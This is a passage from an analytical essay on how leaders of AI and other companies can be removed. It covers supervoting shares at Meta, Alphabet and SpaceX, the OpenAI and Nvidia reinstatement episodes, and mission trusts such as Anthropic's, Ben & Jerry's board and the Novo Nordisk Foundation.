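The vote had no legal force, but it showed every director how many shareholders wanted a change, much as the ballot on Boris Johnson showed his ministers how many Conservative MPs wanted him gone. Diane Del Guercio, Laura Seery and Tracie Woidtke found in 2008 that American boards were more likely to force out their chief executives after campaigns of this kind. The vote would have achieved little against a founder who held 60 percent of the votes, because the directors would still have owed their seats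 to the founder.

### Why the founders gave way

| Leader | Votes the leader controlled | Source of pressure | What the leader gave up | What the leader kept or received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalanick, Uber | Probably a majority with allies | Investors with 40% of the votes, and Uber's need for new money | The job in June 2017; extra votes in January 2018 | A board seat until 2019; about $1.4 billion from selling shares |
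| Neumann, WeWork | A majority | A failed share offering and a shortage of cash | The job and most of his extra votes in September 2019; his board seat in October | A promised package of more than $1.6 billion, part of it credit; later a smaller settlement |
| Eisner, Disney | Very few | A public vote with 43% withheld | The chairmanship that evening; the job in September 2005 | 19 more months as chief executive |

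Kalanick and Neumann could both have fought their removal, but their companies needed outside money. Supervoting shares let a founder outvote investors but not force them to invest. Investors have this leverage only while the company needs their money, and it is strongest just before a financing round closes.

Investors handled the founder's exit better at WeWork than at Uber. Neumann gave up most of his extra votes the day he resigned as chief executive, so he had much less power to obstruct his successors. The investors' letter to Kalanick had secured only his resignation, and Uber then went through months of litigation and board disputes before SoftBank's money gave everyone a reason to settle. Anyone negotiating a founder's exit should cover the founder's title, votes, board seat and any right to appoint directors in one agreement.

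It also helps to offer the founder money for their supervoting shares, because these are the founder's property and a company usually can't cancel them without the founder's consent. Paying someone who has just damaged the company looks unfair, particularly alongside 2,400 dismissals, and it sets an example for the next founder, but it may cost less than a year of litigation.

The pressure worked in these cases, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails. A founder whose company earns enough to fund itself may never receive such a letter.

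### What studies find about dismissals

*What's in a Vote?* (2008), by Scott Smart, Ramabhadran Thirumalai and Chad Zutter, compared American companies that had one share class with those that had two, after they went public. It found that some kinds of chief executive turnover were rarer at companies with two classes, and that turnover in general depended less on performance. In 2009 Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie reported that the wider the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake, the more the chief executive earned and the more often the company made acquisitions that reduced its value.

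Neither result proves that the shares caused the difference. Founders who expect to need protection are more likely to insist on extra votes, and investors may accept those terms mainly from founders they trust. A low dismissal rate could also mean that the controlling shareholder is patient with a good chief executive during a bad year.

The averages also mix two very different situations. Dismissing a chief executive who controls the votes is nearly impossible, but it can be very easy when somebody else controls them. Tom Freston had been chief executive of the media company Viacom for about eight months when Sumner Redstone, who controlled the company, removed him in September 2006. So it matters whether the person running an AI company also controls its shares.

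### Who controls Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes in 2026 | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | 60.8% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | About 52.7% | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, who is also chief executive | 82.3% | Only holders of Class B shares, most of which Musk owns |

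On 1 April 2026, Meta had about 2,196 million Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each, according to its *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg held 99.8 percent of the Class B shares, or about 13.5 percent of all shares. Meta's other directors all count as independent under stock exchange rules. They could legally vote to dismiss him, but he has enough votes to elect a new board.

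At Meta's annual meeting in May, a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5 percent of the vote, according to the newsletter post *Meta AGM Results*. Meta (2026) reported how many shares of each class were present, and those figures imply that if Zuckerberg voted all of his shares against the proposal, at least 78 percent of the other votes cast on it were in favour. The proposal's sponsors put outside support at 88 percent a year earlier. Meta's board also opposed a separate proposal to publish the results by share class, which would have made this calculation unnecessary.

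Alphabet differs because neither founder is chief executive and neither has a majority of the votes alone. If Page and Brin disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the outcome by siding with one of them. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists both founders and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among the nominees for director. Like Freston, Pichai could lose his job as soon as the founders agreed to remove him. Alphabet can also issue Class C shares, which carry no votes, to raise money or pay employees without weakening the founders' control.

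SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, took over Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now develops the Grok models. It sold shares to the public in June. Musk would have 82.3 percent of the votes after the sale if the underwriters bought all the extra shares on offer, according to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had.

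Musk is better protected than Zuckerberg because SpaceX's charter doesn't let the board fire him. Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk* that directors at most listed companies, even those with unequal votes per share, can dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Overseers of several investment funds complained in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that "as a mathematical matter" no one but Musk can fire him.

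Class B shareholders also elect 51 percent of SpaceX's directors, and they keep that right as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could sell much of his stake and still choose most of the board if he held more than half of the remaining Class B shares. According to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), Class B shares generally become ordinary shares when their owners sell them, unless Musk is the buyer. His percentage of Class B therefore grows as other holders sell.

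The bylaws make it hard for shareholders even to propose removing Musk. To submit a proposal, a shareholder must hold 3 percent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for at least six months. The shareholder must also solicit the holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18 percent, so nobody can meet this requirement without asking for Musk's vote. A shareholder also needs a 3 percent stake to sue directors on the company's behalf.

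Outsiders also gain little power over these companies by supplying money. Meta had an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025. SpaceX depends more on investors, because its AI business had an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects. But its June offering, including the extra shares, was worth about $86 billion at the expected price of $135 a share, which would pay for almost three years of AI capital spending at that rate. Investors had their best chance to demand changes before they bought the shares.

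### The case for founder control

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that critics misunderstand the classic work on corporate power. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned about companies with thousands of small shareholders, none strong enough to control a hired manager. Sonnenfeld and Tian think a controlling founder solves that problem, because the founder owns a lot of stock and can supervise the managers. They add that protected leaders such as Warren Buffett at Berkshire Hathaway and the founders of Alphabet have made long bets that paid off. Meta's board makes a similar argument about long-term planning.

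The argument for founder control is strongest where the founder supervises somebody else, as Page and Brin do with Pichai. At Meta and SpaceX the founder is also the manager, which raises Berle and Means's question of who supervises the manager. Successful examples don't settle the matter, because people are more likely to remember protected founders whose bets succeeded than those who wasted the money. Founder control could still help a company that wants to be careful, since a founder with 60 percent of the votes can delay a product or cancel a model without fearing a shareholder revolt. But nobody else in the company can force the founder to do so.

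Despite the criticism, unequal shares are still common in new offerings. Anthropic's filing, for example, creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### Sunset clauses

The usual compromise is a sunset clause, which turns supervoting shares into ordinary shares on a fixed date or after a specified event. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, recommends a seven-year limit. The 2026 proposal at Meta called for a phase-out over seven years, or another period the board could justify. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* contains almost the same request to Alphabet.

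Some evidence supports giving founders temporary protection. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal voting rights had higher valuations than similar companies when they went public, but that the advantage disappeared over the following years. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter had found lower valuations from the start, so the early benefit is in doubt. The two studies agree more closely about older companies, where investors seem to pay less for shares with fewer rights.

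Some sunset clauses end a founder's extra votes when the founder steps down as chief executive. Such a clause would have stopped Kalanick from keeping his extra votes after he resigned, but it also gives a founder another reason to refuse to resign. A fixed end date doesn't have that effect, and it lets the other shareholders know when their votes will begin to count. As the date gets closer, however, the founder may sell the company or press for an extension, so an extension should require a separate majority of the ordinary shares.

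Investors have to get a sunset clause on the founder's extra votes into the charter before the company goes public. After that, the founder can vote it down, as Zuckerberg can every year. Even a seven-year clause agreed in June 2026 would have left Musk in control of SpaceX and its AI models until June 2033. Investors who wanted a say over a frontier AI project would need a much shorter limit, or a separate rule for decisions about the models.

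## Getting through the first days after the decision

Neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had the extra votes that protect Zuckerberg and Musk. Altman had no direct stake in OpenAI when its board dismissed him in 2023, and Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia, where every share carries one vote. Both men left their jobs and were back within two weeks. Most of the pressure to take them back came from outside the board, from employees, investors, a business partner and, in Huang's case, the president of the United States.

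### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors had a duty to its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and investors had no votes. The board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders formed a majority.

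At noon on Friday, 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its models, but it learned of the decision only about a minute before the public did.

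On Saturday, 18 November, investors began pressing the directors to reverse the decision. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices, and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. The directors published nothing that corrected or added to that account.

On Sunday, 19 November, Altman came to the office on a guest pass to negotiate. By then Murati was trying to bring him back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

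**Monday, 20 November.** More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers said Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

**Tuesday, 21 November.** Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman would stay off the board for the time being and an outside investigation would be held.

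OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, up from $29 billion early that year. Shares worth $2 million in that sale would have been worth about $670,000 at the earlier valuation, and perhaps nothing if most of the staff left. The directors could not force the buyers to complete the purchase. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

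Microsoft's offer also made it much safer to sign the letter. Joining a revolt against a board is the same kind of gamble as joining an attempt to remove a leader. An employee who would lose three times as much from failure as they would gain from success has to be more than 75 percent sure of winning for signing to be worthwhile. If a similar job at Microsoft cuts that loss to a tenth, about 23 percent is enough.

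Business Insider later reported that many of the signers didn't really want to work at Microsoft and that some had felt pressured to sign. The letter therefore probably overstated how many would have left, but the directors couldn't have found out without risking the company.

### What came out about Altman's dismissal

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, finances or statements to investors. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning key stakeholders and without giving Altman a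 chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the investigation got their seats through the deal that brought Altman back. Both are reasons to be careful with the report's judgement of his conduct. Its criticism of the process is easier to accept, because the events of that week support most of it.

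In May 2024 Toner finally gave examples on a podcast. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

More came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the outside directors and sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked some of her accounts with the other people involved, and said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced,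 and said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly about the firing either way.

The case went to trial in spring 2026. Toner and McCauley were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Murati said Altman told different people opposite things, and Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about this. When asked whether people he had done business with had repeatedly called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that (Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*). Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced a conclusive document.

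On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected Musk's claims because it found that he had sued too late (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It didn't rule on their merits, and Musk's case was about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board.

The testimony makes the directors' complaint more believable than it looked in 2023. But it comes from fewer independent sources than there are witnesses, because Murati supplied much of what Sutskever wrote, and his memo went to Toner and McCauley. The strongest part of the outside directors' case is what they knew at first hand, such as the Startup Fund. They could probably have published that in November 2023 without exposing anyone on the staff.

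### Nvidia, 29 October to 23 November 2026

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models, and Huang had led it for 33 years. Because he resigned, the case tests whether an exit holds once a board has accepted it, not whether a board can dismiss a leader. People close to the events disagree about how voluntary the resignation was. The chairman, Harvey Jones, said it was voluntary. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Steven Tian (2026) write in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"* that Huang stepped down under pressure from the board.

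On 29 October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang, a former executive of a Singapore cloud company, whom some officials suspected of working for China's Ministry of State Security. No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, according to *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* (Hanson, 2026).

On 8 November, Huang admitted in a message to employees that he had had an affair. Nvidia (2026) announced an independent investigation the same day and said the board "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team".

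On 11 November, after reports of further affairs, one with an executive who reported to him, the board accepted Huang's resignation. Nvidia announced it the next morning without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Jones became the company's first chairman. The shares fell 12 to 14 percent at the opening but were down only about 4 percent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). President Trump wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could replace Huang.

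On Monday 16 November, Trump told reporters that he "would not mind" seeing Huang back. On Tuesday morning Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. That afternoon Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and Jones opened the call with analysts by saying that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Jones now gave a reason for the removal, personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The next day, according to Sonnenfeld and his co-authors, Jones told employees that the directors had also acted because of a "lack of candor".

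Trump administration officials spent the weekend of 21 and 22 November planning Huang's return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). On Sunday afternoon the directors agreed to his return, but they did not tell Nvidia's top executives until the last minute (Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026), citing Bloomberg). Trump publicly called for Huang's reinstatement that night.

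**23 November.** The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as chief executive, president and director.

Nvidia gave two reasons for the reversal. It said a series of meetings with Huang had satisfied the board about his candour and ability to lead, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. The company's own investigation was still under way. The board kept Jones as chairman and began looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. Hours before the call on 17 November, it had announced a new committee of independent directors for national security and export controls.

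*Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose 33 percent at the opening, to $165.57. That implies a previous price of about $124, down from a record of $239.24 in October, so Huang's return recovered a little over a third of the fall. Much of the rest probably reflects the scandal itself, including reports that smuggled chips had reached China and questions about Nvidia's accounting.

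### Whether Nvidia's board had a choice

Many governance experts harshly criticized the board. Umesh Ramakrishnan, a co-founder of an executive search firm, said it had publicly shown its incompetence by reversing its most important decision within six days (Emily Forlini and Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *Incompetent or pragmatic?*). Sonnenfeld, who has studied boards for five decades, says he has never seen a weaker one. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University said that shareholders should demand new directors, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*. Jones has been on Nvidia's board since 1993, and Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told them that directors stop being independent after about eight years.

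Others thought the directors had little choice. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Forlini and Kahn that a board's job is to create long-term value for shareholders, and that the market's reaction suggested this board had done so. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst, said the board had no alternative. Eight days earlier, Ives had told Newsweek that he saw no chance of Huang coming back.

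Fried's argument is a fair account of the directors' legal duty, but a one-day jump in the share price is weak evidence about long-term value. Awkwardly, the argument also implies that the more investors think a chief executive is worth, the more a dismissal costs them and the harder it becomes for the board to enforce any rule against that person.

The reversal probably also weakened the Nvidia board's power to remove Huang in the future. Experts quoted in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang*, described the board as nearly toothless. The new committee and the compliance officer give it better information about Huang. But if it asks him to leave again, employees and investors will remember that it changed its mind in 2026 and will hesitate to commit to a successor.

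### Who could undo each decision

| Who | OpenAI, from 17 November 2023 | Nvidia, from 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Wanted Altman back and the share sale completed; more than 700 signed the letter by day 3 | Thousands wanted Huang back; a petition was circulating by day 5 |
| Capital | Investors wanted Altman back and began pressing the board on day 1 | Investors sold on day 0 and more heavily in the second week; major shareholders pressed for his return |
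| Partners | Microsoft wanted to keep the people and the technology, inside OpenAI or outside it; it offered Altman a job on day 2 | Elon Musk and other tech leaders wanted Huang back and campaigned within days |
| Head of state | No known part | Trump wanted Tim Cook on day 0, was open to Huang by day 4, and his officials worked on the return on days 9 and 10 |

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible, and that threat could have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft would have done well either way, with a stable OpenAI or with most of its researchers.

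Nobody at Nvidia had an equivalent offer. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the petition eventually attracted more than 180,000 signatures. Most of the signers can't have worked at Nvidia, and they gave up nothing by signing. The board was still refusing on 17 November, when the petition, the shareholders' pressure and Huang's own offer were all public.

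In the following days, Nvidia's shares fell sharply and the White House began backing Huang. The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* treats Trump's part as decisive. Trump says the same, though he has an obvious interest in taking the credit. Forlini and Kahn report that he told CNBC he had joined a board meeting by phone, while Huamani and Madhani report that he declined to say whether he had. Because the fall in the shares and Trump's support both favored Huang's return, nobody can measure the effect of either one alone.

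The directors had lost confidence in Huang partly because of a security question, and government officials, unlike investors, could also tell them that the question was closed. Nvidia had good reason to listen to the officials because it needs export licences. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026), sees the episode as part of the Trump administration's wider habit of interfering in management decisions.

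### What a removing body needs before it votes

Most prominent chief executives who leave do not return. Sonnenfeld and his co-authors cite Mark Hurd, who left HP in 2010 over expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor, and Harry Stonecipher, whom Boeing removed in 2005 over an affair. More than 1,000 Uber employees signed a petition for Travis Kalanick's return in June 2017, but he stayed out. They were under a tenth of the staff, and the investors whose money Uber needed had asked him to go. A body planning to remove a leader can work out in advance whether staff and investors will want the leader back. If both will, it needs more preparation than Uber's investors needed.

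#### Reasons it can publish

OpenAI's directors gave a conclusion without any facts, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors, three of them outsiders. Nvidia's board gave no reason on 12 November, then cited a breach of the code of conduct on 17 November and a lack of candour on 18 November. A lack of candour towards the board was also an unusually easy reason to withdraw, because the directors only had to say that they were now satisfied, and nobody outside the board could check.

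Directors do better to cite two or three documented, dated events and to have lawyers approve the text before the vote. Often they cannot, because the evidence comes from employees who fear reprisals or because an investigation is still open. They can still say when they will publish more. They can also announce that they will not consider the leader's return until the investigators have reported. Nvidia's board had a committee and outside counsel in place the day before it accepted Huang's resignation, and such a promise would have given it a reason to wait in the second week. The board might have broken the promise under the same pressure, but that would have damaged its reputation further.

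#### A successor who will stay

OpenAI had three chief executives in five days. Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Bloomberg reported that Shear threatened to leave unless the directors documented their reasons for firing Altman. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, which the staff would probably not have welcomed.

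Kress did better. She stayed, praised the company's team and kept the business running. But from the first day the board described her as a stopgap, and Scribner reports that some people doubted she could match Huang's technical knowledge. Linda Ford of the Chartered Governance Institute told Forlini and Kahn that the board had made no succession plan before the crisis. An open search encourages people to compare the interim leader with the one who has just left, and to suggest that he apply.

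Under a constructive vote of no confidence, a parliament can remove a leader only by electing a successor, and a board can copy this rule by choosing the successor before it votes. By then, the successor should have seen the evidence, agreed in writing to serve for at least a year, and accepted that the staff may protest. If a candidate won't accept those terms, the board will find out before the vote rather than days after it.

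#### Word to those who can undo the decision

The directors gave Microsoft a minute's notice, which left Nadella to make his own plans in public. They could have told him after the vote, a few hours before the announcement, and asked for specific promises, such as to keep supplying computing power and not to hire OpenAI's staff for 60 days. If he had refused, they would have known on Friday what they learned on Sunday night, and could have delayed the announcement or negotiated.

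The warning can leak, so the board should give it only to people who could reverse the decision, and as late as possible. A board can't make a president promise not to interfere, and asking for that promise would invite interference. But before it acts, it can ask the responsible agencies for a written assessment of any security concern. Nvidia's board got the government's view just before it reversed its decision, and that view became its reason for reversing.

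#### Secure pay for the staff

Employees who expect to lose most of their savings have a strong reason to want the old leader back, whatever they think of the board's reasons. OpenAI's directors didn't control the price or the buyers in the pending share sale, but they could have waited until it closed or lined up a replacement buyer at a lower guaranteed price. But waiting would have let investors buy on terms that assumed Altman would stay, which raises a legal problem.

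Employees of a listed company can watch the value of their stock fall. Kress told analysts that Nvidia would take care of its employees during the transition, but the company could not promise them a share price. It could have offered extra stock to those who stayed for a year, at the expense of other shareholders. This costs much less than losing the staff, but it works only if the board announces the offer along with the departure, before employees have committed themselves to a petition.

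### Secrecy, execution and profit

Toner has defended the secrecy at OpenAI. She said that as soon as Altman suspected the plan, he would have done everything he could to undermine the board, so the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. In May 2024 she and McCauley argued in The Economist that the episode showed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called for governments to regulate AI companies.

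Critics say the directors had the legal power and perhaps a good case, but wasted both by acting in a hurry, without explaining their decision or consulting anyone. WilmerHale's findings and Sutskever's testimony support this view. So does the staff's reaction, which the directors could have predicted by asking how many employees were waiting to sell shares.

The directors had good reason to keep their plan secret until the vote, because a chief executive with Altman's contacts could have lobbied Sutskever, who changed sides within three days anyway, or rallied investors first. After noon on Friday they no longer had a plan to hide from Altman, but over the next four days they still gave the staff no examples of the conduct behind the firing. The need to protect Murati and other sources explains part of that silence, but not why the directors said nothing about the Startup Fund.

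The broader claim about profit is harder to test. Nvidia's board avoided some of OpenAI's mistakes, since the scandal was public, the interim leader stayed, and the company had just reported record results. The removal lasted a week longer than at OpenAI but still failed, which gives Toner and McCauley some support. But Nvidia also had no succession plan and changed its explanation twice, and OpenAI never had to deal with a president. At Uber, the investors wanted the founder out. This suggests a narrower version of their claim, that directors will struggle to remove a leader when the people who supply the money and labour expect to lose by it.

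OpenAI's directors misjudged their staff, by Sutskever's account, and they withheld reasons they could have given. It is unclear whether the decision would have held if they had prepared better, because nobody has yet seen a well-prepared board remove a popular AI chief executive against the financial interests of its staff and investors. Until that happens, supporters of stronger boards and supporters of regulation can both cite the same five days as evidence for their view.

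## Giving the power to a trust or foundation

The directors who dismissed Altman did not depend on investors or a founder with extra votes for their seats. Other companies can keep investors and founders from controlling the power to remove a leader by letting a trust or foundation choose the directors.

A company usually gives a trust power over its leadership by issuing it a special share that carries only the right to elect and remove certain directors. The trustees choose those directors, who vote with the rest of the board on who should be chief executive. The trustees therefore can't dismiss a chief executive themselves, but they can replace directors they chose who refuse to do so.

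Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in this way. The Trust holds one share, called Class T, which lets it choose most of the board but gives it no part of the profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewal (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so founders and investors can't simply fill the Trust with friends.

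These protections have drawbacks. Outsiders can't vote out trustees who do the job badly, and when trustees make a mistake, other people lose money. A trustee who disagrees with the others may not last long, because the others decide each year whether to reappoint them. A trust that supplies neither money nor labour has nothing to withhold if the company's staff or investors ignore it.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

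Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little. Their company needs money from investors, help from larger partners, and the goodwill of founders and employees who own shares. All of these groups lose when the guardians put the mission ahead of profit.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who defended Nvidia's board, and Idan Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that guardians may also do too much. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but nobody can write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, because that benefit can't be measured. The guardians answer only to themselves. They may cost investors a great deal and still leave the mission worse off than if they had done nothing, which the paper calls "double trouble".

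Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission conflicts sharply with profit: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI "fully insulated" because investors had no way to dismiss them. They call Anthropic's guardians "partly insulated" because a supermajority of stockholders could end their powers. By their count, both companies with fully insulated guardians ended up in double trouble.

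Two cases are very few, and the label fits OpenAI less well than Ben & Jerry's. Applying it to OpenAI assumes that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly for safety, but the lawyers hired by the new board concluded that product safety was not the reason. Fried and Reiter also count the later departure of safety-minded researchers as damage to the mission. Some of those researchers may have left because the attempt to remove Altman failed, rather than because the directors made it.

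### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for their ice cream and progressive politics. By 1999 the company's shares had fallen almost 50 percent from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an 11-seat board with two of its own appointees and nine independent directors. The independent directors elected one another, and only a majority of them could have one removed.

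The agreement split the power to run the company between the board and Unilever. The board looked after the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors. The board could not remove the chief executive, who made the decisions that the board had no power to veto.

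For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors say that when the chief executive proposed closing a Vermont factory in 2008, they objected and Unilever kept it open. They did not need a public fight to save it, so the arrangement could serve the mission while both sides wanted it to work.

It broke down over sales in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. A local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s and sold it both there and in the settlements. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. That October the company and Zinger limited the licence to the State of Israel, but Zinger kept supplying the settlements. He apparently had little choice, since Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell to customers because of where they live.

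In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, told Unilever that the board would announce the end of those sales. On 19 July Ben & Jerry's told Zinger that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022, and published the decision. The directors had wanted a statement that did not mention further sales in Israel, but the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in the country under a different arrangement. The directors then gave NBC their own statement contradicting the company's. They had formal authority to object to a licence, but did not control the company's website or the staff who would have had to carry out the decision.

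Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz joined Unilever's board in 2022. Unilever's chief executive announced his departure that September. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after its failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK, so the boycott can't account for all of the damage.

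The directors' attempt to end sales in the settlements by the end of 2022 led Unilever to sell the Israeli business to Zinger that June. He could now sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements indefinitely under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued in July. A judge refused to block the sale in August, and the two sides settled in December.

In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of suppressing their statements about Gaza. In March 2025 they said it had dismissed the chief executive, David Stever, without the consultation it had promised in 2000. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and in December 2025 new term limits ended Mittal's time on the board. Most of the independent directors left soon afterwards. Formally, only the independent directors could remove one of their own, but the new limits had much the same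 effect.

Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of these disputes, which is a reason to read the paper's account of the directors' motives with some care. Fried and Reiter think the directors exceeded their mandate, since the company's articles called its mission "nonpartisan" and its historical causes were things like sustainable farming and fair wages. The directors said the decision fell within the social mission. Whoever is right, the two sides could disagree because the agreement described the mission only in general terms.

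The case is also weaker evidence about removal than the paper's use of it suggests. The Ben & Jerry's directors could not choose the chief executive, so Unilever always had someone in place to carry out its decisions. Guardians who elect most of a company's board don't have that limitation.

### Why Novo Nordisk's foundation got its way

In 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation met little resistance when it replaced most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the large Danish drug company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation owns about 28 percent of the company's capital but has about 77 percent of the votes because its shares carry extra voting rights.

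In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. The company's shares had lost more than half their value since mid-2024, as its American rival Eli Lilly took over much of the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company until 2016, began attending its board meetings as an observer.

The foundation and the board then disagreed about how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add some new skills and keep most of its members, while the foundation wanted a larger change. On 21 October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced that they would step down. Shareholders met on 14 November and elected Sørensen as chair, along with several other new directors.

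The foundation had enough votes to win by itself, so the directors had no reason to force a contest. More importantly, few of the people who could have undone the change wanted to. The foundation funds its grants mostly from the company's earnings, and a fall in the share price hurts it as much as it hurts any other shareholder. Investors who disliked the foundation's methods still shared its goal of a more successful company. Fried and Reiter make a similar point about Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling trust also does well when the company does.

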